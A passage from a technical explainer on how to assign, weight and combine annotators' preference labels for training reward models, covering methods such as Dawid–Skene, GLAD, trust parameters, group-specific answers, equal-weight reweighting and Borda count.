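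This is consistent with their error bound, described earlier, which is lowest when every label comes from a different person, because the bound doesn't show that one label is enough to find somebody's weights. A large pool of people makes the shared features representative, and collecting several labels from each person makes it possible to tell them apart. Their analysis also shows that if everyone agrees, a model that allows for individual differences may need more data to reach the same accuracy as one that doesn't.

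### How to assign the items

The minimum number of labels per person follows from what the company wants to learn:

| Aim | Minimum labels per person |
|---|---|
| The share of people who prefer each response | 1 |
| How much people differ from one another | 2, with an identifier |
| One person's weights on d features | d, and usually several times as many |

These minimums rarely conflict with the best way to divide a budget. In the earlier example with recruitment costs, the best plans gave each person 13 labels to estimate an average and 30 to estimate the average weight on length. Both are well above two, and 30 is enough to start learning a few individual weights if the pairs are informative. The need for linked labels is therefore a reason to avoid collecting only one label per person, but not a reason to use a pool of 20 people.

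Here is one way for 400 people to provide 12,000 labels, with 30 from each person:

| Type of item | Labels per person | Total labels | Different items |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items that nobody else labels | 22 | 8,800 | 8,800 |
| Shared items, each with 20 annotators | 6 | 2,400 | 120 |
| Repeats of the person's own earlier items | 2 | 800 | None |

The shared items can also serve as the densely labelled subset described earlier. The 800 repeats, about 7% of the labels, measure the average noise in the pool but not any single annotator's consistency.

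The company should assign items at random but make sure that each person's pairs cover several kinds of difference. An annotator might see some pairs that differ mostly in length, others in tone and others in whether the chatbot refuses. Including some pairs with large differences makes individual tastes easier to detect, but the company should also include close calls because the reward model has to learn from them too.

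With random assignment, any two annotators will also rarely label the same shared item. If each annotator labels six of the 120 shared items, two annotators will have an average of 0.3 items in common. This is enough for a model that compares people through features, but not for comparing two people directly. A company that needs direct comparisons can give everyone the same six items, but it will then cover far fewer prompts.

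Every label in the final dataset should include its annotator's identifier. Adding a "no preference" option to some of the shared items would show how many choices were forced, and keeping those answers separate would prevent them from being counted as real preferences.

If the company plans to personalise its reward model, it should also keep some annotators out of the main training set. For example, it could train on 360 people, then use 20 labels from each of the other 40 to fit that person's weights and their remaining ten to test the predictions. Testing only on new items labelled by the 360 would show how well the model predicts people it was trained on, and could hide a failure to adapt to anyone else.

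## Combining labels when some annotators differ systematically

When labels conflict, a company that keeps annotator identifiers can estimate how each person tends to err and give some people's labels more weight, instead of just counting votes. Every method for this relies on an assumption about why people disagree. If that assumption is wrong, the company can end up treating a minority's taste as an error or accepting a shared mistake as correct.

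### Majority vote

Majority vote, the simplest aggregation model, picks the label that most annotators chose. It suits annotators who are equally accurate and make mistakes independently. Suppose three people independently judge whether a response is safe. One is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time. Their majority is right 79% of the time, so it would be better to use only the most accurate annotator's labels.

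A majority label also hides how close the vote was. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard preference training treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. Sometimes there is no majority. In MultiPref, which has four labels per pair, counting annotators equally produced a tie on 12% of pairs.

### Estimating each annotator's errors

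Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the best-known alternative for medical records, where nobody knew the patient's true answer. Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, which shows how often that person gives each label to each kind of item. A strict safety annotator might have this one:

| | Answers "safe" | Answers "unsafe" |
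|---|---|---|
| Response is safe | 60% | 40% |
| Response is unsafe | 1% | 99% |

A "safe" answer from this annotator multiplies the odds that the response is safe by 60, while an "unsafe" answer multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by only 2.5. As Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) stress in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, a biased annotator can therefore still be very informative. But an annotator who answers "unsafe" 90% of the time regardless of the response has no effect on the result.

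The company knows neither the true labels nor the matrices at the start, so the method alternates between them:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for example from the share of votes for each option.
2. Use these guesses to fill in every annotator's matrix. An item that is 80% likely to be safe counts as 0.8 of a safe item and 0.2 of an unsafe one.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each true label, and update the overall share of safe items.
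4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For step 3, take the three annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The strongest answers "safe" and the other two answer "unsafe". If safe and unsafe responses are equally common, the calculation is:

safe: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072

unsafe: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

P(safe) = 0.072 ÷ (0.072 + 0.018) = 0.8

The model gives more weight to the strongest annotator's label than to the label the other two chose. When it next estimates the matrices, it counts this item as 0.8 of a correct answer for the strongest annotator and 0.2 for each of the others. Each round fits the labels at least as well as the one before, but the method can converge on a solution that is not the best overall.

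How common a category is also affects the probability the model gives it. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three annotators choose a category that applies to only 20% of items, and the model gives that category a probability of 11%. If the categories were equally common, the same three labels would give it a probability of 34%.

Passonneau and Carpenter also tested the approach on real data. Crowdworkers identified the meanings of 45 words in context, with up to 25 people labelling each instance. The model was confident about most instances, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and collecting the labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. This is evidence for using large pools of untrained annotators when an item has a correct answer.

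Preference data is harder for two reasons. Most pairs have only one label, so there is no other label to compare it with. Also, when the two answers are randomly ordered as A and B, an annotator's preference for short answers shows up in the confusion matrix only as low accuracy.

### Allowing for item difficulty

Dawid–Skene assumes that each annotator's error rates are the same on easy and hard items. Huang and colleagues, who use it for preference labels, argue that estimating labels and accuracies together protects annotators who were assigned many ambiguous pairs. I think it can still penalise them. When the model assigns each response in a pair a 50% chance of being the better one, it credits every annotator with half a correct answer, whichever response they chose. If half of an annotator's pairs are this ambiguous and they are right on 90% of the clear ones, their estimated accuracy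 would be about 70%.

GLAD, a model from Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, adds a term for each item:

P(label is correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

An annotator with an ability of 1 is right 95% of the time on an item with an easiness of 3, and 55% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.2. An annotator with an ability of zero is guessing, and one with a negative ability tends to give the opposite of the true label.

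In one simulation, 50 annotators labelled 1,000 images, half of them hard. Everyone was right on the easy images, but on the hard ones strong annotators were right 95% of the time and weak ones 54%. Majority vote mislabelled 11.2% of the images, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. The paper gives the ratio of strong to weak annotators as 25 to 1, but these error rates fit only the reverse, with about two strong annotators and 48 weak ones, because with 48 strong annotators the majority would almost never be wrong.

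In the simulation, weights based on overall accuracy give weak annotators too much influence on hard images. The weak annotators were right 77% of the time over all the images. These weights make a strong annotator's label count only three times as much as a weak one's, but on a hard image it should count about 18 times as much.

GLAD also did better on real labels. Twenty crowdworkers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed enjoyment or were merely social. GLAD's combined labels matched those of certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority vote. But an even split over a photograph probably means the smile is hard to read, whereas an even split over two chatbot responses may mean people want different things. GLAD would treat both as difficult items with one right answer.

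### Trust parameters and reversed annotators

A reward model can estimate reliability without first combining the labels. The usual approach multiplies the gap between two scores by a trust parameter, α_i, for each annotator:

P(annotator i prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_i(r_A − r_B)))

When two responses' scores differ by one point, an annotator with a trust of 1 picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. A trust of 0 gives 50%, and a trust of −1 gives 27%. Someone who misreads a scale by taking 1 to mean "best" would have a negative trust. Their labels contain as much information as anyone else's once the model reverses them.

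Shejole and Agarwal (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate scores and trust together by alternating between steps, much as Dawid–Skene does. In their experiments, the method held up well against random clickers and annotators whose labels were reversed.

An older model, Crowd-BT, instead gives each annotator a probability q of reporting the preference the formula predicts and 1 − q of reporting the opposite. The two kinds of model differ most on obvious pairs. With a gap of four points, an annotator with a trust of 0.5 and one with a q of 0.9 both pick the better response about 88% of the time. With a gap of eight, the first picks it 98% of the time and the second 90%. A low trust therefore describes an annotator who misses small differences, while a low q describes one who makes mistakes or misunderstands regardless of the gap.

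Either model can work with one label per item, because the reward model links similar items. But the labels alone don't determine which direction of the scores is right. If we reverse the sign of every score and every trust parameter, their products stay the same, and so do all the predicted choices. For example, the model fits equally well whether we treat people who like long answers as reliable and people who like short ones as reversed, or the other way around.

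The sign therefore needs an anchor. Whitehill and colleagues suggest two: a prior assumption that most annotators have positive ability, and items whose true labels the company already knows. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, rely on the majority. Their training starts with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero for everything, so the first update follows whichever direction most annotators favour. They compared this with a large random starting reward, using simulated groups of four annotators who each labelled different pairs. The table shows how often 200 runs ended up with the right direction:

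| Annotators | Reward starts at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

The anchor is in effect a majority vote over annotators. With ten annotators, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when there were equal numbers of each.

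The method can help a lot when most annotators are reliable. In a simulated robot task with three reliable annotators and one whose labels were reversed, its success rate was about 85%, compared with near zero for standard training. In a walking task with few labels, replacing a random annotator with a reversed one usually improved the result, because the model could learn from the reversed labels.

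All of these labels were simulated, and deliberate reversal may be rare in practice. Passonneau and Carpenter found no evidence of it in any of their datasets. In preference data, an annotator with negative trust is more likely to have misread the scale or to have different tastes, and only misreading the scale justifies reversing the labels. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's labels could override a legitimate minority view.

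### Results on preference data

Huang and colleagues tested reliability weighting on human preferences. They estimated a confusion matrix for each of MultiPref's 227 annotators, with "tie" as a third label, and used the matrices to infer the preferred response in each pair. They then dropped the inferred ties and gave more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. The weighting was mild. When annotators are equally reliable, a unanimous vote gives a pair a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 vote 0.59 and an even split 0.50.

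The table shows how Llama-3-8B performed after different versions of direct preference optimisation. Both benchmarks measure how often a language-model judge prefers Llama-3-8B's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures adjust for answer length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| Equal votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Equal votes, least confident labels removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
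| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Inferred preferences only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full method | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from inferring the preferences. This step also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%. Ties were excluded, so the full method trained on about 7,400 pairs, compared with about 9,200 for the equal-votes version. Some of the improvement may therefore come from dropping disputed pairs, which a company could do without knowing who gave which label. Removing the least confident labels was enough to achieve about half of the gain on Arena-Hard. A better control would drop the same number of pairs, starting with those where the vote was closest.

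Results on HelpSteer2 strengthen this doubt. That dataset has no annotator identifiers, so the researchers treated each of the six positions in the list of labels as if it were a person. The method still improved most of the results. The positions differed in their scoring patterns, which may reflect something about the people behind them, but the gains are weak evidence that estimating individual reliability helps.

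The benefit also varied with the training method and the model. With SimPO, a relative of direct preference optimisation, Qwen2.5-7B's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 73% to 80% on MultiPref. On HelpSteer2, ordinary SimPO cut Llama's Arena-Hard score from 37% to 6%, and reliability weighting brought it back only to 26%. With direct preference optimisation on MultiPref, Qwen's Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

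*RE-PO* (2025) applies a similar method to MultiPref but scores annotators by how well their labels fit the preferences of the model being trained. Most annotators scored close to 1, with a persistent tail of low scores that the paper attributes to noisy annotators. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the average score was 0.65, and the lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs. The two scales aren't comparable, but the contrast shows that measured reliability depends on what the labels are compared with, and that a low score can reflect too few labels rather than careless labelling.

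A rough calculation suggests how much weighting annotators' votes can help. If half of a large pool is right 90% of the time and the other half 60%, a simple majority of three random annotators is right 84% of the time. Knowing each annotator's accuracy and weighting the votes accordingly raises this to 88%. Collecting two more labels per item and taking a simple majority of the five would do slightly better, at 90%.

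*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) found gains of a similar size with a method that weights people by how their labels vary together. In simulated groups of 7 to 15 people, the method beat majority vote about 90% of the time, usually by less than four percentage points. The advantage was larger when people's error rates varied more.

### Different true answers for different groups

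All the methods so far estimate one true answer per item. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) allows each group of annotators to have its own. The model assumes that on each item an annotator either gives their group's true answer or ignores it and labels by personal habit. The researchers call the second case spam, although it includes any departure from the group's answer. The model estimates each group's answers and how often each annotator departs from them.

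In simulations, 500 items each received five labels from a pool of 150 annotators, or about 17 labels per person. A minority group made up 20% of the pool. As the minority and majority disagreed on more items, majority vote and Dawid–Skene became worse at recovering the minority's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of them and remained accurate for the majority. NUTMEG's estimates of each annotator's carefulness correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes each item has a single true answer.

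Representing a small group accurately takes many more labels per item. When the groups disagreed on 20% of items, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of the pool, but even 15 were not enough for a group that made up 10%. This is largely because the simulation assigned annotators at random. With five labels per item, 59% of items have no label from a 10% group, and with 15 labels, 21% have none. Assigning two members of the group to every item would be much cheaper than collecting 15 random labels.

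The researchers tested NUTMEG on real data using POPQUORN's ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with annotators grouped by gender, age, race or education. They trained classifiers on the combined labels and measured how well the classifiers predicted the spread of opinion among new annotators in each group. NUTMEG's labels gave the best predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. This fits the finding in *Who and What?* that no demographic characteristic had an effect of its own on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings.

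The assumption of one answer per group is also too strong for many safety labels. For the DICES conversation about "the lynching tree", which 70% of Black and 36% of White annotators called unsafe, NUTMEG would probably record "unsafe" as the true answer for the Black group and "safe" for the White group. It would preserve the difference between the groups but treat about a third of each group as spammers on that item.

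### When a 70–30 split looks like unanimity

Suppose ten annotators all compare the same pairs of equally accurate answers, one long and one short, shown in random order. Seven always prefer the long answer and three always prefer the short one.

A simple version of Dawid–Skene, with one accuracy per person, starts from the vote shares and gives the long answer a 70% chance of being truly better. The seven therefore have an estimated accuracy of 70% and the three an accuracy of 30%. In the next step, each vote for the long answer multiplies its odds by 0.7/0.3. Each vote for the short answer does the same, because the model now expects those three people to be wrong more often than right. The odds in favour of the long answer become

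(0.7 ÷ 0.3)^10 ≈ 4,800 to 1

The model has turned a 70–30 split into near-certainty and counted the minority's votes as evidence against their own view. If the company wants to know what share of people prefer long answers, it would get the right result from a simple count but not from this more sophisticated method.

Now suppose the company's policy is to choose the shorter answer when both are accurate, and the seven ignore it. The labels are the same, so the model again scores the seven as almost perfect and the three, who followed the policy, as almost always wrong. You can't tell from the labels alone which case applies. Hiring more people from the same pool only increases the model's confidence. With 70 people on one side and 30 on the other, the odds are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)^100.

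A shared bias can also mislead the model when annotators are less predictable. Dawid–Skene multiplies probabilities as if people made their mistakes independently. If six annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 answer "unsafe" and one with an accuracy of 0.9 answers "safe", the model's probability of "safe" is 44%. But if the six always make the same mistakes, their labels carry no more information than one label, and the probability should be 86%. High agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes because, as Passonneau and Carpenter note, two people who always give the wrong answer agree perfectly.

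Annotators with minority tastes can also lose influence on questions that aren't about taste. Suppose that half of the pairs are about length and half are about facts, and that everyone is right on 90% of the factual pairs. The model scores the three annotators who like short answers as wrong on every length pair, which gives them an overall accuracy of about 45%. It then gives almost no weight to their labels on factual pairs, even though these are as accurate as anyone's. Similarly, in simulations by Hosseini and colleagues, a person who reversed only some of their labels ended up with a trust near zero or slightly above it.

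Giving an annotator a low weight has much the same effect as excluding them, so it raises the same concern as the filter that reportedly flips 18.6% of PluriHarms verdicts. Before reducing anyone's weight, the company should check whether low-scoring annotators give the same label when shown an item again, because careless annotators often contradict their earlier labels, while those with a coherent minority view repeat them. Collecting two repeat labels from each of 40 low-scoring annotators gives 80 in total, enough to distinguish 90% self-agreement from the 50% expected from random clicking.

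The company can also look for groups among the low scorers. Chhan and colleagues simulated 11 people who wanted a robot to run forward and four who wanted it to jump high, all judging the same 100 pairs. The four had clearly lower weights, roughly below zero. With 150 people, standard clustering software found the two groups without being given the number of groups. Combining labels within each group then recovered that group's preferences with an error of about 1% or less.

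Once the robot had learned to do both things, the two groups preferred the same behaviour and could no longer be told apart. A company looking for a minority with different preferences should therefore include pairs that force a choice between qualities people may value differently. It would also need everyone to label the same pairs, as in a pilot's crossed block.

### How many labels a reliability score needs

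Suppose an annotator's true accuracy is 80%. Even if the company knows every correct answer, the standard error of an accuracy estimated from n labels is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ n)

| Labels | Standard error | 95% interval if 80% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 points | 49% to 94% |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 71% to 87% |

An annotator who gets eight of ten labels right could be excellent or no better than chance. Someone whose true accuracy is 80% also has an 11% chance of getting all ten right. If a model uses that perfect score as the person's true accuracy, it treats them as never wrong, and their label overrides everyone else's. The uncertainty is larger when the model also has to estimate the correct answers. Estimating a full confusion matrix increases it further, because with three possible labels, ten items leave only about three for each row.

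Adding imaginary labels to each person's record prevents the most extreme scores. For example, the company could give everyone four extra correct answers and one extra error. Ten out of ten then becomes 14 out of 15, or 93%, and five out of ten becomes 60%. After hundreds of real labels, the addition hardly changes the score. Passonneau and Carpenter similarly add a fraction of a label.

This problem favours smaller pools with more labels per person. If 2,000 people gave 12,000 labels, six each, the standard error of each person's estimated accuracy would be 16 points, compared with about two points if 40 people gave 300 each. With 30 labels per person, as in the earlier plan for 400 people, it is about seven points, which is enough to identify most random clickers but not to rank careful annotators. But I doubt that better weights justify shrinking the pool, since they often help less than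 two extra labels per item would and can't correct a bias that the 40 people share.

### Gold items, groups or a different pool

The golden questions described earlier, or gold items, can reveal a bias that most annotators share, and this takes far fewer labels per person than scoring individuals. If 400 people answer two gold items each, the company learns the pool's accuracy on those items to within about three percentage points but learns almost nothing about any one person.

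The gold items should test for the suspected bias. If the suspected bias is toward longer responses, the longer response should be correct in half of the items and the shorter one in the other half. If annotators get 90% right when the longer response is correct and 60% right when the shorter one is, they are probably judging partly by length.

Liu and colleagues suggest using a few tens to a hundred golden questions. They select the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, then have experts check them. In most of the six datasets, the model's preferences matched human labels on more than 90% of these pairs. The expert check is essential because a reward model trained on biased labels may be most confident on pairs that match the bias. In a test with 90 annotators, hidden golden questions separated careful from careless annotators better than obvious instructions such as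 "Please select the first option".

| Problem | Do more annotators from the same pool help? | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | Yes, if each item gets more labels | More careful work on each label |
| A small pool that missed one camp by chance | Yes | None without new people |
| A bias that most of the pool shares | No | Gold items if there is a correct answer; a different pool if the target is another population's taste |
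| A coherent minority with low reliability scores | No | Equal weights or a separate answer for each group |
| A group too small to appear on most items | Only slowly | Recruiting from that group and assigning its members to every item |
| Too few labels per person for stable scores | No, and a fixed budget makes it worse | More labels per person, imaginary labels or equal weights |

A company can use different methods to combine labels for different questions about the same response. If annotators rate accuracy and style separately, as Coyne's advice to split the task implies, Dawid–Skene with some gold items suits the accuracy labels, while equal weights suit the style labels. A preference for short answers then doesn't reduce an annotator's weight on either question.

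## Whose judgements the reward model learns

Most preference pairs have only one label, so there is usually nothing to combine before training. Training combines the annotators' judgements by fitting one set of scores to all their labels. Annotators who supply more labels have more influence on those scores.

### Influence in proportion to labels

Ordinary reward-model training adds up an error term for every label and ignores who gave it. Suppose a project has 100 annotators and 20 of them supply 80% of the labels. Each of the 20 supplies 4% and each of the other 80 supplies 0.25%, so a prolific annotator counts 16 times as much as one of the others. The effective number of annotators is:

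1 ÷ (sum of squared shares) = 1 ÷ (20 × 0.04² + 80 × 0.0025²) ≈ 31

The pool's average therefore depends on individual tastes about as much as an average over 31 people who each gave the same number of labels. If the 20 busiest annotators always preferred long answers and the other 80 always preferred short ones, 80% of the labels would favour long answers. The fitted reward gap would then favour long answers by 1.39 points, whereas counting every annotator equally would favour short answers by 1.39 points.

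These proportions come from Anthropic's HH project. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data when the researchers reviewed their workforce. Training gave every comparison equal weight. If the same concentration held across all 115 annotators in HH, the effective number would again be about 31. The workforce changed during the project, so the final number may differ. Outsiders can't calculate it because the public data doesn't separate individual annotators' labels.

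*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a precise version of this weighting. The proof assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that the training pairs resemble the choices the model will later face. A model trained on pooled labels then has the same average effect on each person as a lottery. For every choice, the lottery draws one annotator, with chances proportional to the number of labels each gave on that question, and follows that annotator's preference. In the example, the 20 prolific annotators would decide four out of five choices.

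The lottery describes a model that picks responses with the fitted probabilities. Reinforcement learning usually pushes the chatbot further towards the higher-scoring response than those probabilities would. Perfectly optimising the training objective with a penalty τ of 0.1 would multiply the odds of a long answer by 4^10, or about a million.

### Giving each annotator equal weight

A company that has kept annotator identifiers can divide each label's weight by the number of labels its annotator gave. Every annotator then counts equally, but labels from people who gave only a few have more influence, and so does the noise in them.

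Suppose the 100 annotators gave 12,000 labels on different items, with 480 from each of the 20 and 30 from each of the 80. With the variances from the pilot's made-up ratings (15 for annotators and 85 for everything else), the variance of the average label is:

| Weighting | From annotator differences | From items and noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label counts equally | 0.488 | 0.007 | 0.495 |
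| Every annotator counts equally | 0.150 | 0.023 | 0.173 |

Reweighting more than triples the variance from items and noise, to what it would be if the company had collected only about 3,700 labels. The total variance still falls by almost two thirds, because the average no longer depends so heavily on 20 people's tastes. In this example, reweighting would increase the total variance only if the annotator correlation ρ were below about 0.008. For factual questions with a ρ of 0.001, reweighting would make the total variance 2.4 times as large.

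If precision is the only aim, each annotator's total weight should be proportional to 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m), where m is the number of labels that person gave. With a ρ of 0.15, a prolific annotator should count about 1.2 times as much as each of the others, instead of 16 times. This formula assumes that annotators who label more have the same tastes on average as those who label less. If they don't, equal weights are safer.

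Weights can also correct the balance between groups, but this reduces the effective number of annotators more. Suppose a group makes up 30% of the public but only ten of 100 equally busy annotators. Giving those ten people 30% of the total weight reduces the effective number of annotators to 69. If the pool included only two members of the group, the effective number would drop to 20, and two people's tastes would represent 30% of the public. Weighting can't correct the balance if the pool includes no one from the group.

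### A larger pool from the same source

Hiring more people through the same channel gives a more precise estimate of what people on that channel think. Suppose 60% of the workers on one website prefer long answers, compared with 50% of the public. A sample of 1,000 workers would give a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 63%, which excludes the public's true figure. A random sample of 25 people from the public would estimate that figure with about the same typical error, roughly ten percentage points, but the larger sample would look far more trustworthy because its confidence interval is much narrower.

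PRISM was an attempt to draw annotators from a broader population as well as to recruit more of them. Kirk and colleagues recruited English speakers through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They matched their UK and US samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and set up 33 other national studies to balance world regions. The participants were born in 75 countries, but the sample still skews towards White, Western and educated people.

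For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues at Meta hired annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. Of the 3,603 annotators, 2,215 belong to subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. This balancing is useful, but people who take online labelling work may still differ from others of the same age, gender and ethnicity. Most stable differences between annotators aren't explained by demographics, so annotators who match the census as a group can still have unusual preferences.

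A varied pool of annotators also needs varied responses to judge. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people across the same five countries to choose between responses written to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or individual self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. The 21 language models they tested leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers, and their English responses matched only 41% of people's value scores. When a model generated four responses to the same prompt, 60–80% of the sets contained no response with traditional values, or none that emphasised economic and physical security, so an annotator who wanted such a response couldn't have chosen one.

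The researchers then tested how much the choice of responses matters for training. They kept PRISM's prompts but replaced the human labels with those of an AI judge that always favoured a particular value. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses expressed that value barely more often than before. When one model wrote four deliberately different responses to each prompt, the fine-tuned models won about 70–90% of comparisons with the original models. The judge was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the responses, and recruiting another thousand annotators would not have produced it.

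### Comparing reward models with people's opinions

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores of seven open reward models with the opinions of demographic groups. One source of opinions was OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions with answers from 60 groups of Americans. Each reward model scored every answer to a question. Elle converted the scores into percentages, much as the Bradley–Terry formula does for two responses, and measured how far these were from each group's answers.

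The choice of reward model made the largest difference. Across models, similarity to the PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But the groups matched best were largely the same from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and matched some religious groups and people at the political extremes less well. Adding a description of the target group to the prompt did not remove these biases.

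The rankings could also be similar because the reward models barely distinguish between answers. A model that scores every answer nearly the same produces nearly equal percentages, which will be closest to those of groups whose members are evenly divided. Several such models would match the same groups best without sharing any opinions. Comparing each model with one that gives every answer the same score would help to show whether this explains the similarity. The seven models also date from 2023. In addition, an audit of finished models can't distinguish the influence of annotators from that of the text used to train the underlying language models.

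In a closer test, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 Community Alignment annotators from their own choices and 15 features of the responses, then calculated how well a model trained on the pooled labels would serve each person. It would serve some people worse than choosing between responses at random. So would a model designed to maximise the average benefit across annotators. Setting a minimum benefit for each person protected those who did worst but reduced the average, mainly because of a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

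The number of people harmed is uncertain, because some of the apparent conflicts may be estimation errors. The median annotator in the dataset made 67 comparisons, which is not many for estimating 15 weights. A company could check by holding out some of each person's labels and testing whether the people who appear to be harmed reject the model's choices in those labels.

### Borda count

Even with equal weights and a representative pool of annotators, a reward model must combine conflicting preferences into a single score. With enough data, ordinary training produces a model that ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative.

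*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a reward model's scores rank responses by their actual win rates against the alternatives. Training raises or lowers each response's score until its predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so after training it also means a higher actual one. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give every response any score.

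Shirali and colleagues use an example about the length of a summary to show how this ranking can differ from average reward. Three equally common types of people assign these rewards:

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward | Win rate against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

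The medium summary wins although its average reward is the lowest. Types A and C like it slightly more than the short summary, so each chooses it over the short one 73% of the time. Type B prefers the short summary much more strongly and chooses it 95% of the time, but this isn't enough to outweigh the two mild preferences.

The fitted winning margin is only 0.013 points, but it still affects the chatbot. If the chatbot is equally likely to write each of the three lengths at the start and τ is 0.1, it will write a medium summary 36% of the time after training. Training on the true average rewards instead would reduce this to 2% and raise the average reward from 1.21 to 1.33.

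Whether the medium summary is a bad choice depends on the company's aim. It gives everyone a reward of 1, while each alternative gives two of the three types nothing. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. This may suit a chatbot that has to give everyone the same answer, though critics usually object that it rewards blandness.

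The winner can also depend on which other responses the company includes, which is harder to defend. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, increasing a third response's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the top two, although nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more labels or hiring more annotators doesn't solve this, because it happens even with unlimited data. The company can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which kinds of response to compare, and how often.

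### Split pairs with decisive scores

Many companies take a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. With enough annotators, the medium summary would win both of its head-to-head votes by 50.3% to 49.7%, but both wins would appear unanimous in the training data.

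Real datasets contain many split votes. In their study of disagreement, Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

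The researchers read samples of these pairs to see why annotators disagreed. Differences in length were a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the responses were a factor in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than simple noise. Without repeat labels from the same annotators, though, some of the disagreement could be due to individuals labelling inconsistently.

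One reward model was trained on HelpSteer2's combined labels to predict helpfulness scores on a five-point scale. On new pairs of responses where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points. Where annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions, the average gap was 1.34 points. A chatbot trained with this reward model would therefore learn to favour one side of a dispute almost as strongly as an answer that nobody rejected.

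Training on every individual label made the reward models less decisive overall, but they still didn't separate contested pairs from agreed ones. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response identified contested pairs better than standard models did, by 0.16 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To train such a model, a company needs several people's labels on at least some pairs.

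### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a training method can lose when people disagree. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. In the summary example, always writing a medium summary gives a ratio of 1.33/1, or 1.33.

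They put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and use a number β to describe how reliably people choose the response they value more. If one response is worth 1 to a person and another is worth 0, the person picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99% of the time when β is 5. When each person gives one anonymous comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

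This is 1.08 for a β of 1 and 2.53 for a β of 5. With a β of 5, some populations would receive no more than about 40% of the best possible average utility, however many people the company hired. More reliable choices make the problem worse because they contain less information about how strongly people feel. Someone who picks the better response 99% of the time gives almost the same labels as someone who picks it every time.

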